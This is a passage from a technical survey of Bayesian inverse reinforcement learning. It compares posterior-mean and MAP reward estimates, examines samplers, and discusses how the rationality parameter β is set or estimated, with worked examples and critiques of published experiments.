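3. The expected policy loss is E[V*(s, R)] − E[V^π(s, R)]. The first term is the same whatever the learner does, so the policy with the highest expected value has the lowest expected loss.

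In the two-state example, an agent in A that goes to B and stays there earns 9b, and one that stays in A earns 0. The posterior mean of b is 0.42, so going to B earns 9 × 0.42 = 3.8 on average, and the learner should move to B. Any other posterior with the same mean would give the same answer.

Ramachandran and Amir stated the theorem for every p-norm of the vector of losses, but it holds in general only for p = 1, which adds up the losses of the states. Suppose an agent can start in either of two states, and in each it chooses between an exit worth 0 and a gamble. Two reward functions are equally probable. The gambles in the first and second states are worth 1.1 and 1 under one reward function, and −1 and −1.1 under the other. Their averages are 0.05 and −0.05, so the policy for the mean reward gambles only in the first state. Under either reward function it loses 1 in one state and nothing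 in the other, so its expected loss is 1 for every p. Gambling in both states loses nothing under the first reward function, and 1 and 1.1 under the second. Its expected loss is 1.05 for p = 1, but only 0.74 for p = 2, the Euclidean norm, so there it beats the policy for the mean reward. The error does not affect the 2007 experiments, which added up the losses.

The theorem applies to a learner that cares only about its average return and will learn nothing more about the reward while acting. A learner that wants protection against bad outcomes needs more of the posterior than its mean. The theorem also assumes that the learner has the same transition probabilities as the expert, although the proof would also work in a different environment if the learner knows the new probabilities and computes a new policy with them. The proof fails when the learner is also uncertain about the transitions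 and this uncertainty is correlated with the reward, because the average of w · R is then no longer the product of the averages. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) infers the reward together with the expert's beliefs about the environment. It returns a joint MAP estimate but notes that an approximate full posterior would be feasible. A learner that planned with the mean reward and the mean transition probabilities would not have Ramachandran and Amir's guarantee.

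Finally, the expectation is taken over the observer's posterior, which may be far from the truth. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computed the optimal policy for the mean of a set of MCMC samples on 100 random grids. Returns were scaled so that, under the true reward, a random policy earns 0 and the optimal policy earns 100. Averaged over the posterior, the policy for the mean reward earned 112.1, against 64.0 for the truly optimal policy. Under the true reward, the policy for the mean reward earned only 75.4. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares, and the truly optimal policy crosses uncovered squares where the posterior still allows for negative rewards. The experiment did not include a MAP policy for comparison.

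### Choi and Kim's five-state chain

Choi and Kim accepted that the posterior mean minimises squared error, but objected that the error is averaged over all reward functions, including infinitely many whose optimal policies differ from the observed behaviour. They considered the MAP reward more robust because finding it means comparing the posterior at individual reward functions rather than averaging over all of them.

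The example has five states in a row, s₁ to s₅, and γ = 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a₂ always leads to s₁. The true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a₁ is optimal everywhere. The observer knows that the three middle rewards are zero and sees the optimal action in each state. The two unknown rewards lie between 0 and 1, and their priors are Gaussians with variance 1, centred on the true values.

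The posterior mean fell outside the reward optimality region, the set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. The optimal policy for the mean took a₂ in s₁, so an agent that reached s₁ never left. The MAP reward led to the expert's policy. Under a uniform prior, the policy for the mean took a₂ in s₂ as well as in s₁, while the MAP reward again led to the expert's policy.

If a move off either end leaves the agent where it is, the expert's policy is optimal as long as R(s₁) is at most 0.26 times R(s₅). Taking a₂ only in s₁ is optimal for ratios from 0.26 to 0.32, and taking it in both s₁ and s₂ is optimal from 0.32 to 0.40. The posterior means must therefore have had ratios in these two ranges, so the mean under the Gaussian prior missed the expert's region by at most 0.06. Even so, under the true rewards, an agent in s₁ earns only 1.0 by staying there, compared with 2.14 by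 following the expert.

The priors helped the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim write that the prior mean was set to the true reward, but cutting the Gaussians off at 0 and 1 moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54, and only the peak stays at the true reward. Before any observation, the reward at the prior's peak already gives the expert's policy, while the mean reward makes a₂ optimal in every state. Five observations moved the mean far enough to get four of the five actions right.

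Under the uniform prior, the MAP estimate depends only on the likelihood. The likelihood of the five observations rises with R(s₅) and falls with R(s₁), so the MAP reward is at the corner where R(s₁) = 0 and R(s₅) = 1. This estimate leaves out the small reward in s₁ but still gives the right policy.

### Where the mean and the expert part ways

Rewards outside the optimality region keep some posterior probability because the softmax allows the expert to make mistakes. With β = 1, an expert with the true rewards would choose a₁ in s₁ only 53% of the time, since the two actions differ in value by 0.11, so seeing a₁ there once provides little evidence about the rewards. An observer who believes this model should treat the action as a possible mistake. By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the policy for the mean reward is then the best choice in expectation, even where it differs from what the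 expert did.

Choi and Kim judged the estimates by whether they reproduce the expert's policy, which makes sense if the expert is known to be optimal, as it was in their example. But an observer who knows the expert is optimal should use a very large β. As β grows, the likelihood approaches 1 inside the optimality region and 0 outside it. The region is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, so the mean of any distribution over it also lies in it. In the five-state chain with a uniform prior, the posterior mean approaches (0.09, 0.67) as β grows, and the ratio of 0.13 is well within the limit of 0.26.

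*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) assumes a perfect expert. Its posterior is a Gaussian prior truncated by the linear optimality constraints, so finding the MAP reward is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. The posterior mean and the MAP reward both make the expert's policy optimal, so Choi and Kim's objection does not apply.

This argument requires the observer to know the expert's action in every state. If some actions are unknown, the rewards that fit the observed ones need not form a convex set. In the fork-and-hall problem, entering the hall returns 8.1 times the reward of the room the agent then picks, x or y, while the dead end returns 0. Suppose a perfect expert enters the hall, but the observer doesn't see which room it chooses and considers only two rewards possible, (1, −3) and (−3, 1), with equal probability.

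Entering the hall is optimal under both rewards, but their mean is (−1, −1), for which the dead end is better. The policy for the mean reward therefore contradicts the one action the learner saw. This is correct, because the expert knew which room was good and the learner does not. A learner that adopted either of the two equally probable rewards would enter the hall, walk into a room that has a 50% chance of being bad, and earn −8.1 on average.

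Agreement with the expert is therefore the wrong test when the expert knows something that the learner cannot infer, but it is reasonable when the expert is nearly optimal and the goal is to reproduce the expert's behavior in the same states.

### Climbing to the peak

Finding the MAP reward is an optimisation problem:

R_MAP = argmax over R of [log Pr(O | R) + log P(R)]

Choi and Kim searched for the most probable reward by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the reward a small step in the direction in which the posterior rises fastest. This requires derivatives of Q*. They proved that V* and Q* are convex functions of the reward and differentiable almost everywhere, which Neu and Szepesvári had shown earlier for Q* by a different argument. The derivative can fail to exist only at rewards for which several policies are optimal and their values change at different rates as the reward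 changes.

For the softmax and rewards on states, the gradient of the log-likelihood of one observation has a simple form:

β [ψ(s, a) − Σ_a′ Pr(a′ | s, R) ψ(s, a′)]

Here ψ(s, a) lists the expected discounted visits to each state after taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The step raises the reward of states that the observed action leads to more often than the model's actions do on average. In the two-state example with β = 5 and b = 0.2, moving from A leads to 9 discounted visits to B, and staying for one step leads to 8.1. The model gives moving a probability of 0.71, so the derivative with respect to b is 5 × 0.9 × 0.29 = 1.3. The derivative is positive for every b, so the MAP value under a uniform prior is at the bound.

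Each step would normally require solving the MDP for the new reward and inverting a matrix. Choi and Kim avoided much of this by storing every policy they had solved for, together with the inequalities that define its optimality region. After a step, the program does the following:

1. It checks whether the new reward still satisfies the inequalities of the current policy. If so, it reuses the stored results.
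2. If not, it looks for another stored policy whose inequalities the reward satisfies.
3. Only if there is none does it solve the MDP, and it adds the new policy to the store.

This made the method 1.5 to 4.2 times as fast. The bigger saving over PolicyWalk came from needing far fewer iterations. But gradient ascent is certain to approach the highest peak only if the log posterior is concave, which it may not be with a softmax likelihood. If it isn't, the method finds a local peak that depends on where it starts.

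### Older algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim also used MAP estimation to unify earlier work. Many IRL algorithms maximise a score for how well a reward fits the behaviour, plus a term for which rewards they prefer. If the score is f(O; R), one can call exp(β f(O; R)) a likelihood and turn the preference into a prior, and the algorithm's output becomes a MAP reward. Besides Ng and Russell's algorithm for sampled trajectories, their theorem covers four methods:

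| Method | What f measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The expert's estimated value minus the optimal value, or the square of this difference | Gaussian |
| MWAL, a game-theoretic method | The smallest difference, over all reward features, between the feature's value under the optimal policy and under the expert | Uniform |
| Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching | Minus the squared difference between a softmax policy and the observed action frequencies, weighted by how often the expert visits each state | Uniform |
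| Maximum entropy IRL | The log probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

The theorem makes the assumptions of these methods easier to compare and shows how to add prior knowledge to each. However, it is weak evidence for preferring the peak, because almost any method that maximises a score can be rewritten this way. Only the last of the four scores is the logarithm of a probability of the data. The others would need a normalising constant that depends on R, and including it could move the peak, as it did for Ramachandran and Amir's unnormalised formula.

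### The gridworld results

Choi and Kim compared the two estimates on grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 squares. A move failed with probability 0.3 and went in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions with one reward weight each, drew the true weights from a Gaussian with mean zero, and used a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Each data set contained 10 trajectories of 50 steps from the expert's policy, and they averaged the results over 10 data sets.

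The table shows the cases where both estimates used the softmax likelihood and have results. The weight error is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights. The value loss is the expert's value minus the learned policy's value, both under the true reward.

| States | Weights | Prior | Weight error, mean | Weight error, MAP | Value loss, mean | Value loss, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
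| 576 | 36 | Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 0.16 |
| 576 | 144 | Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 64 | Gaussian | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 1,024 | 256 | Gaussian | 1.71 | 1.62 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 576 | 36 | Uniform | 3.27 | 4.45 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 576 | 144 | Uniform | 5.67 | 8.46 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1,024 | 64 | Uniform | 3.78 | 5.68 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 1,024 | 256 | Uniform | 7.89 | 10.50 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

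Choi and Kim's claim that MAP was "consistently better" on both measures holds only under the Gaussian prior. Under the uniform prior, the MAP weights were 33% to 50% further from the true weights than the posterior mean was in every case, and MAP had the larger value loss in one of the four cases (1.63 against 0.35).

Even under the Gaussian prior, MAP had a weight error 3% to 5% lower than the sampled posterior mean. This needs an explanation, because no estimate can have a lower expected squared error than the exact posterior mean if the weights come from the prior and the behaviour comes from the likelihood. The likelihood was wrong, since the expert was optimal and did not choose by softmax, and with ten data sets some of the difference could be chance. The chain may also have been too short. An average of ten independent posterior samples has an expected squared error 10% above that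 of the exact mean, or about 5% in distance, so a chain with about ten effective samples could produce a gap of this size. A short chain would also fit the odd result that the sampled mean did worst in the smallest problem under the Gaussian prior, with a value loss of 2.21.

The weight errors are probably weak evidence of learning in any case. For 576 and 1,024 weights, where only MAP had results, its errors under the Gaussian prior were 2.40 and 3.17. Guessing zero for every weight would give almost the same errors, 2.4 and 3.2, if the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1. The paper gives 0.1 as the variance, but then guessing zero would give errors of 7.6 and 10.1, and 500 observed steps could hardly be enough to estimate 1,024 weights so much more accurately than that.

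Under the uniform prior, MAP's errors in these two problems were 13.87 and 18.21. Choosing the weights at random between −1 and 1 would give errors of about 14 and 19. We would expect this similarity if gradient ascent started from random values, because the posterior is flat wherever the data have no influence, so gradient ascent leaves a weight there at its starting value. The exact posterior mean would put such a weight near zero.

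The value losses are better evidence, and MAP had the lower loss in seven of the eight cases. But they compare a gradient method with a particular run of a sampler, so the differences could reflect the quality of the sampling as well as the choice of estimate.

### The car race

The second experiment was a simulated car race with 3,150 states, five actions and γ = 0.99. The reward had five weights, for reaching a goal, being off the track, and driving on the track at zero, low or high speed. Attempts to change speed succeeded with probability 0.6 at high speed and 0.9 otherwise. The weights had Gaussian priors with variance 1, centred on the true value of 1 for the goal weight and on 0 for the others.

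Both estimates recovered the policy of a slow, careful expert. For a fast expert, who values high speed at 0.1, the policies differed:

| | Fast expert | Posterior mean | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal weight | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| High-speed weight | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Steps to reach a goal | 20.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Steps at high speed | 12.4 | 22.2 | 16.0 |

Both estimates put the value of high speed at about three times its true value, and no weight differed by more than 0.04 between them. Yet with the mean reward, the car stayed on the track at high speed for longer and needed eight more steps to finish. A small change in the reward can abruptly change the optimal policy, so two estimates that describe the expert equally well can lead to very different behavior.

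The differences in steps to the goal and in speed were statistically significant, but they concern one expert whose goal weight was at the peak of the prior. The theorem about the mean is about the average over all rewards in the posterior, and an estimate that is best on average can be worse than another estimate for a particular reward. Testing the theorem would require many experts with rewards drawn from the prior.

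### What the peak depends on

Another problem with the MAP estimate is that it depends on the scale used to express the quantity. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls it a well-known defect that, for continuous quantities, transforming the most probable value does not in general give the most probable value of the transformed quantity. This happens because a density is probability per unit of length, and a nonlinear change of scale stretches some parts of the range more than others. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) gives the new density as the old one multiplied by a factor for the local stretching. If that factor varies, the peak can move.

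In the two-state example, an analyst might write b = tanh(u), a common way of letting a program search over all real numbers while b stays between −1 and 1. The posterior density of u is proportional to

(1 − tanh²u) / (1 + exp(−4.5 tanh u))

and it peaks at u = 0.36, which corresponds to b = 0.35. The prior, the likelihood and the observation are the same as before, but the MAP estimate of b has fallen from 1 to 0.35. The probability that b is positive is still 0.85, and the median is still 0.48. The mean of u doesn't correspond to the mean of b either, but returns are linear in the reward and not in u, so a learner that wants the highest average return knows which of the two to use. MAP estimation has no comparable reason for preferring one scale.

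*Measuring Statistical Evidence* calls the problem subtle and says it should disappear once the analyst divides the range into meaningful steps. With equal steps in b, the most probable step is next to b = 1, and with equal steps in u, it is near 0.35. The analyst would need a reason to consider one kind of step more meaningful.

The MAP reward can also contradict the behaviour, the fault Choi and Kim found in the mean. If b has a Gaussian prior with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, β = 1, and the agent moves from A to B once, the MAP value of b is about −0.85, so the learner would stay in A. Under the Laplacian prior used earlier, the mean after one move was 0.61, but the MAP value was exactly 0, which makes every policy optimal.

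Ramachandran and Amir objected to the MAP reward because a single peak poorly describes a posterior with several peaks. That is true, but the mean can be a strange description too. In the hall example, the mean was (−1, −1), a reward that the observer considered impossible. A researcher who wants to know what the expert values should report both peaks. The mean is useful in that example only for choosing what to do.

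### Comparisons since 2011

Later work has mostly repeated one side of the argument or left the choice open. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates Choi and Kim's case against the mean, while Brown and Niekum list both the mean and the MAP reward as ways to estimate the expert's reward.

A more direct comparison comes from five Atari games. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, inferred rewards from 12 mediocre demonstrations and labels that said which of two demonstrations was better. The likelihood depends on the total reward of each demonstration, so this is not IRL from state-action pairs, but the question of how to summarise the posterior is the same. They trained one policy on the mean reward and one on the MAP reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from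 Preferences*, repeated the comparison with features of the game screen learned in a different way. The average game scores over 30 runs of each policy were:

| Game | 2019, mean | 2019, MAP | 2020, mean | 2020, MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 879 | 1,843 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 393 | 420 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 450 | 570 | 488 | 135 |
| Seaquest | 967 | 571 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 1,438 | 1,440 | 1,119 | 961 |

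The MAP reward did better in four games in 2019 and in two in 2020. Several of the differences are tiny, and in Enduro MAP went from a clear win to a large loss. The choice of estimate seems to have mattered less than the features and training details.

The 2019 results for Breakout also show that training did not find the optimal policy for the mean reward, which is the policy the theorem describes. Averaged over the posterior, the policy trained on the mean reward collected a total reward of 88, and the policy trained on the MAP reward collected 2,030. A policy that never releases the ball collected 6,256, because the inferred rewards favoured letting the game run on. By linearity, that is also its total under the mean reward, so an optimal policy for the mean reward would have collected at least as much. Never releasing the ball scores no points, so a better optimiser would have made the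 mean look much worse in this game because of a fault in the posterior.

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, inferred rewards that depend on what happened earlier, such as a reward for reaching an office only while carrying coffee. They represented each reward as a small machine whose internal state records the relevant history. These machines can differ in their internal states and transitions, and it is unclear how to average them, so Topper et al. searched for the most probable machine by simulated annealing, a random walk that accepts fewer and fewer moves to less probable machines. In three grid tasks, the learner earned at least as much as the noisy expert, for example 2.0 against 1.37 per episode. The difficulty of averaging machines is a good reason to use a MAP estimate, but it doesn't apply to ordinary rewards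 on states, which can always be averaged.

The median has also been used in practice, but for Q-values instead of rewards. In simulated control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues' learner took the action with the highest median Q* across the posterior samples. This avoids solving another MDP for the mean reward, but each sampled Q* is calculated as if the learner will know the true reward from the next step onwards. In the hall with rewards (1, −3) or (−3, 1), entering has a Q* of 8.1 under both, so its median and mean are also 8.1. The learner would enter and then have to pick a room without knowing which was good, for an average return of −8.1.

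## 2011 onward: the rationality temperature as an unknown

Every posterior so far has depended on β, which the analyst chose in the examples. The choice matters because β controls how much the observer learns from each action. Estimating β from the demonstration is also difficult, because the observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is careful with weak preferences or careless with strong ones.

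### How β weighs a mistake

At β = 0, the agent chooses at random whatever its reward, so the likelihood is the same for all rewards and the posterior equals the prior. As β grows, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to rewards that make every observed action optimal. Rewards that make several actions equally good get less weight, because the agent chooses each of m tied optimal actions with probability 1/m. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues derive these limits for a single choice in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022).

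In the limit, a single mistake rules out the true reward. Suppose the true rewards in the two-state example are (0, 1), and the agent mistakenly stays in A once. The table shows the odds against this mistake under the true reward, and how strongly the mistake favours the constant reward (0, 0) over the true one. The last column gives the number of correct moves needed to cancel that evidence.

| β | Odds against the slip | Factor in favour of (0, 0) | Correct moves needed |
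|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 2 | 6.0 to 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 90 to 1 | 46 | 6 |
| 10 | 8,100 to 1 | 4,100 | 12 |
| 25 | 5.9 billion to 1 | 3.0 billion | 32 |

A correct move can at most double the odds in favour of the true reward over the constant reward, because the constant reward already gives that move probability 1/2, but a slip can reduce those odds by any factor.

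The same data can therefore support opposite conclusions at different values of β. Take the earlier demonstration of ten choices, nine leading to B and one to A, and suppose that (0, 1) and (0, 0) are the only candidates, with equal prior probability. At β = 2.44, the demonstration favours (0, 1) by 40 to 1. At β = 7.7 it favours neither, and at β = 25 it favours the constant reward (0, 0) by almost 6 million to 1. Ghosal and colleagues state that the observer becomes more confident as β increases, but their proof only compares the two ends of the range, and in this example the observer is as uncertain at β = 7.7 as at β = 0.

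This reversal happens because the candidates have fixed sizes. If b − a could take any value, the observer would infer a smaller difference when β is larger. The likelihood would still peak at β(b − a) = 2.44, so at β = 25 the best estimate of b − a would be about 0.1.

### Only the product of β and the reward matters

The same trade-off exists in every MDP. Because the value of every policy is linear in the reward, multiplying all rewards by a positive number c multiplies every value by c and leaves the best policy unchanged:

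Q*(s, a) under cR = c × Q*(s, a) under R

Dividing β by c at the same time leaves the product βQ* unchanged for every state and action. The softmax probabilities therefore stay the same, as does the likelihood of any demonstration, however long. Soft Q-values behave the same way, because their entropy bonus is proportional to 1/β and so also grows by a factor of c.

In the two-state example with a = 0, the likelihood is the same for β = 5 and b = 0.4 as for β = 2 and b = 1. In both cases βb = 2, and the agent moves out of A with probability 0.86.

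A value of β therefore can't be interpreted without the units of the reward. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioural studies that put people's β between 4 and 16 when utilities range from 0 to 1. In the paper's own setting, users' values are typically around half a cent, so the same range becomes 800 to 3,200 when values are measured in dollars. The discount factor also affects how consistent an agent a given β describes. In the fork-and-hall problem, entering the hall is worth 8.1 times the better room's reward at γ = 0.9 and 98 times at γ = 0.99, so the same β describes a much more consistent agent at γ = 0.99.

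The scale of the reward does not affect the optimal policy for a single reward function, but it can affect the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward. Samples with larger rewards have more weight in the average, so the policy can depend on how the priors divide the product of β and the reward between the two factors.

### Fixing the scale

The simplest solution is to fix β and put a proper prior on the reward. The size of the inferred reward then reflects how consistently the agent acted, while the prior's width encodes how consistent the observer expected the agent to be.

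If β is unknown, a bounded reward prior still leaves much of the answer to the analyst. Suppose that a = 0, b is uniform between 0 and Rmax, and β has the exponential prior density exp(−β), with mean 1. The observer has watched for so long that βb = 2 is certain. The posterior density of b is then proportional to

(1/b) exp(−2/b) for 0 < b ≤ Rmax

where the factor 1/b comes from changing variables from β to the product. With Rmax = 1, the posterior means are 0.77 for b and 2.8 for β. With Rmax = 10, they are 4.7 and 0.67. Further observation would change none of these numbers. The bound therefore assumes that the observer knows how large a reward can be, and the prior on β assumes knowledge of how consistent agents usually are, measured in the same units.

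Another option, used by Brown and Niekum and by Ghosal and colleagues, is to fix the length of the reward vector. This assumes that everyone's preferences have the same total strength, so the model must represent a person who hardly cares about the outcome as someone who chooses carelessly.

Fixing the length of the weight vector may also fail to determine β. In the two-state example with one weight per state, (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71) both have length one. The first with β = 2 and the second with β = 1.41 give the same likelihood, because adding a constant to both rewards still doesn't change it. Setting a = 0 as well leaves only b = 1 or b = −1, and then the observer can estimate β.

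### A joint prior on rewards and policies

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treated the agent's policy as a second unknown. They had called the 2007 likelihood ad hoc, and their model makes the link between reward and behaviour an explicit part of the prior:

P(R, π) = P(R) P(π | R)

The agent's reward comes from the first distribution. Its policy comes from the second, which describes how an agent with that reward might behave. The posterior for the reward averages over all these policies:

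P(R | O) ∝ P(R) ∫ Π_i π(a_i | s_i) P(π | R) dπ

The model does not require a softmax. For example, P(π | R) could be a distribution over how far the policy falls short of the optimum. For their algorithms, however, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restricted the policy to a softmax over Q*, so that R and β together determine it. A prior on policies then reduces to a prior on β, for which they used a Gamma distribution. The likelihood of a reward becomes

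Pr(O | R) = ∫ Π_i [exp(β Q*(s_i, a_i)) / Σ_a exp(β Q*(s_i, a))] p(β) dβ

where the integral runs over all positive β. In their experiments they used Gamma(1, 1), which is the exponential prior exp(−β) from the calculation above.

Averaging over β makes large mistakes less damaging. In the earlier example with a gap of 9 between two actions, the worse action had a probability of 0.00012 at β = 1. Averaged over the exponential prior, its probability is 0.068, because the agent may have a β close to zero. This model has one β for the whole demonstration, so one bad mistake also reduces how much the observer learns from the other actions. The sparse-noise model of Zheng and colleagues instead has a separate β for each action.

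### Two samplers

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's first sampler is a direct use of the Metropolis-Hastings rule:

1. Draw a reward R from its prior and a β from the Gamma prior.
2. Solve the MDP for R and compute the softmax policy for this β.
3. Compute the probability of the observed actions under this policy.
4. Divide it by the same probability for the current sample, and use this ratio to accept or reject the new pair.

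The prior does not appear in the ratio because the proposals are already drawn from it. In the published algorithm, step 3 also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior and leave an improper flat distribution on β. An earlier draft correctly uses the likelihood alone, but has "max" where the acceptance rule needs "min". These look like printing errors, although it is unclear from the text which version the experiments used.

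A proposal from the prior ignores both the data and the current sample. If a demonstration established only whether each of 20 rewards was above or below the middle of its range, about one proposal in a million would get all 20 right. A chain of 10,000 steps would probably never contain one. PolicyWalk could approach a matching set of rewards gradually.

The second sampler combines Metropolis-Hastings with Gibbs sampling, a method that updates one group of unknowns at a time while holding the others fixed. It uses an extended model in which rewards are random. In the experiments, R(s) is the probability that the agent receives a reward of 1 in state s, and otherwise it receives 0. The observer does not see these payments, so the sampler keeps a guess at the whole sequence and repeats these steps:

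1. Given the guessed payments, draw a new R. If the prior is uniform and the guess has h payments in n visits to a state, that state's R(s) comes from a Beta(1 + h, 1 + n − h) distribution.
2. Draw a new β from the Gamma prior, and accept or reject the pair (R, β) by its likelihood, as in the first sampler.
3. Given the current R, draw a new sequence of payments along the observed path.

This also produces a distribution over the rewards the agent received, which may be useful in behavioural experiments. The proposals now stay closer to the current reward function. If a state has R(s) = 0.5 and the agent visited it 100 times, the next proposed value is typically about 0.07 away. More visits make the steps smaller, so long demonstrations can slow the sampler.

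### A learner that outperformed its demonstrator

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging the results over 100 environments of each kind. In the MDPs, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the mazes, a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the agent to a random adjacent square.

The demonstrator chose actions by a softmax over Q*. Each chain had 10,000 samples, with 2,000 steps of burn-in, and the prior for each state's reward was uniform between 0 and 1. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis computed the optimal policy for the estimated reward and added up, over all states, how much value it lost under the true reward. In the plots of the earlier draft, the demonstrator's β ranges up to 20, the demonstrations are up to 5,000 steps long, and the environments have 10 to 200 states.

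The policy from the Metropolis-Hastings sampler lost less value than the demonstrator's own policy in all settings, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. The hybrid sampler did better than the demonstrator in some settings but was less consistent, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed to having to estimate the rewards received as well. The game-theoretic method MWAL performed about as well as the demonstrator and never better. Ng and Russell's linear program and the 2007 Bayesian method did not improve on the demonstrator on average, and were often much worse.

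The two-state example shows how a learner can outperform its teacher. With rewards (0, 1) and β = 1, the demonstrator chooses B 71% of the time and earns 6.4 on average from state A. A learner that infers only that b > a always chooses B and earns 9. The demonstrator's mistakes are random, so they largely cancel out in the inference, and the learner does not copy them.

But the learner could have removed these mistakes without inferring a reward, by copying the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state. The experiments did not include this comparison. The inferred reward should help most in states with few observations, where the most frequent action is unreliable.

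The comparison with the 2007 method is also hard to interpret. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blamed its results on a "very restrictive prior", but the acceptance ratio they give for it contains the exponentials of the Q-values without the softmax denominators. Some of their method's advantage could therefore come from its normalised likelihood.

The Gamma(1, 1) prior on β did not fit all the demonstrators well. On average, fewer than one in 10,000 draws from it exceeds 10, so the first sampler could hardly ever propose the right β for the most consistent demonstrators. Rewards could not exceed 1, so larger rewards could not compensate for a β that was too low. The results for those demonstrators were still good, which suggests that underestimating β did little harm to the learned policy.

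### Measuring rationality by lost reward

It is hard to say in advance whether a person's β is 2 or 20. In a follow-up, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) introduced a prior on how close the policy is to optimal, which they considered more natural to specify. An observer may well have an opinion about how much reward an expert loses through mistakes.

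Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, related β to the average reward a person gives up. If a person settles for an average reward ε below the best available, the highest-entropy way of choosing that meets this condition is a softmax. Each ε corresponds to one β, and a larger ε means a smaller β.

For two actions whose values differ by g, the average loss is

ε = g / (1 + exp(βg))

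The average loss is 0.26 in the two-state example with rewards (0, 1) and β = 1. At a given β, it is highest when βg is about 1.28, where it equals 0.28/β. An agent choosing between two actions therefore loses at most 0.28 per choice on average when β is 1, and at most 0.028 when β is 10. The average loss is small when the actions are nearly equal in value, because each mistake loses little. It is also small when their values are very different, because the agent rarely makes a mistake.

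However, the derivation applies to one set of options, so it does not justify using the same β in every state. Someone who loses 0.26 on average when the gap is 0.9 has β = 1. If they also lose 0.26 on average when the gap is 9, their β in that state is 0.39. Using a common β means assuming that people lose less on average when the stakes are high, which is an empirical claim.

### Values set by hand

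Most work has continued to fix β by hand. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier papers often left it out, which sets it to 1, or chose a value by a rule of thumb. According to Brown and Niekum, papers with expert demonstrators had used values from 25 to 500. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe β as their judgement of how optimal the expert is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, estimates a distribution over Q-values but takes β as given.

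Michini used β = 0.95 with a simulated expert that chose the optimal action with probability 0.95 and a random action otherwise. But β multiplies the action values in the softmax and is not itself a probability, so its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which had a magnitude of only 0.01 in this test. With γ = 0.93, the values of two actions could differ by at most 0.27, so under the true rewards the softmax would give odds of no more than 1.3 to 1 in favor of the better action. The inferred rewards would have to be much larger than the true ones to explain such a consistent expert.

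Michini's modified sampler also raised the posterior ratio in the acceptance rule to a power that began at 25 and increased over time. This is equivalent to counting the prior and every observation at least 25 times. It helps the sampler find a peak, but if the posterior is roughly normal, the samples spread at most a fifth as widely as they should.

Brown and Niekum tested what happens when β is wrong. In 200 random grids, their simulated demonstrator took the optimal action 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. They used posterior samples to compute an upper bound on the value a learned policy would lose. The true loss rarely exceeded this bound with β between 1 and 10, but often did with β = 50, because the method treated random actions as evidence about the reward.

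With four actions, this demonstrator takes the optimal action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so the odds of the optimal action over any one of the others are 17 to 1. If the gap in value between them is 0.2, a softmax with β = 50 puts those odds at 22,000 to 1. A β of 14 would match the demonstrator at this gap but not at others, because the demonstrator's error rate does not depend on the size of the gap.

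### Measuring β with a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β in a separate calibration phase. They told a person which reward to maximise, recorded the person's choices, and picked the β that made those choices most probable. Specifying the reward also fixes its scale, so the choices determine β. The method assumes that people pursue an assigned reward as carefully as they pursue their own goals.

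Their simulations used a grid of 10 × 10 squares in four colours, with a reward weight for each colour. They approximated the space of rewards with 1,000 points, so they could compute the posterior exactly and did not need MCMC. The feedback was a demonstration, a choice between two paths, or a decision about when to stop a moving robot. For each kind of feedback, they fitted β to five responses under each of four known rewards, then used five new responses to infer an unknown reward. The fitted β had a mean error of about 0.05 for all three kinds.

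They compared the fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with the true value. When the simulated person was much noisier than the default implied, the fitted β gave much better policies, nearly as good as those from the true β. When the person was more consistent than the default implied, using the default did little harm to the policy but increased the error in the reward weights. They therefore recommend underestimating β when in doubt.

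Part of their theoretical explanation for this is sound. If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × the reward lost), so assuming a large β can bring that likelihood close to zero. Their other claim, that the true reward has the highest likelihood at any β if the person chooses optimally, is false because the proof leaves out the softmax denominator. In the two-state example, an agent with rewards (0, 1) moves out of A, but the reward vector (−0.71, 0.71) has the same length and gives this move a higher probability than the true rewards do.

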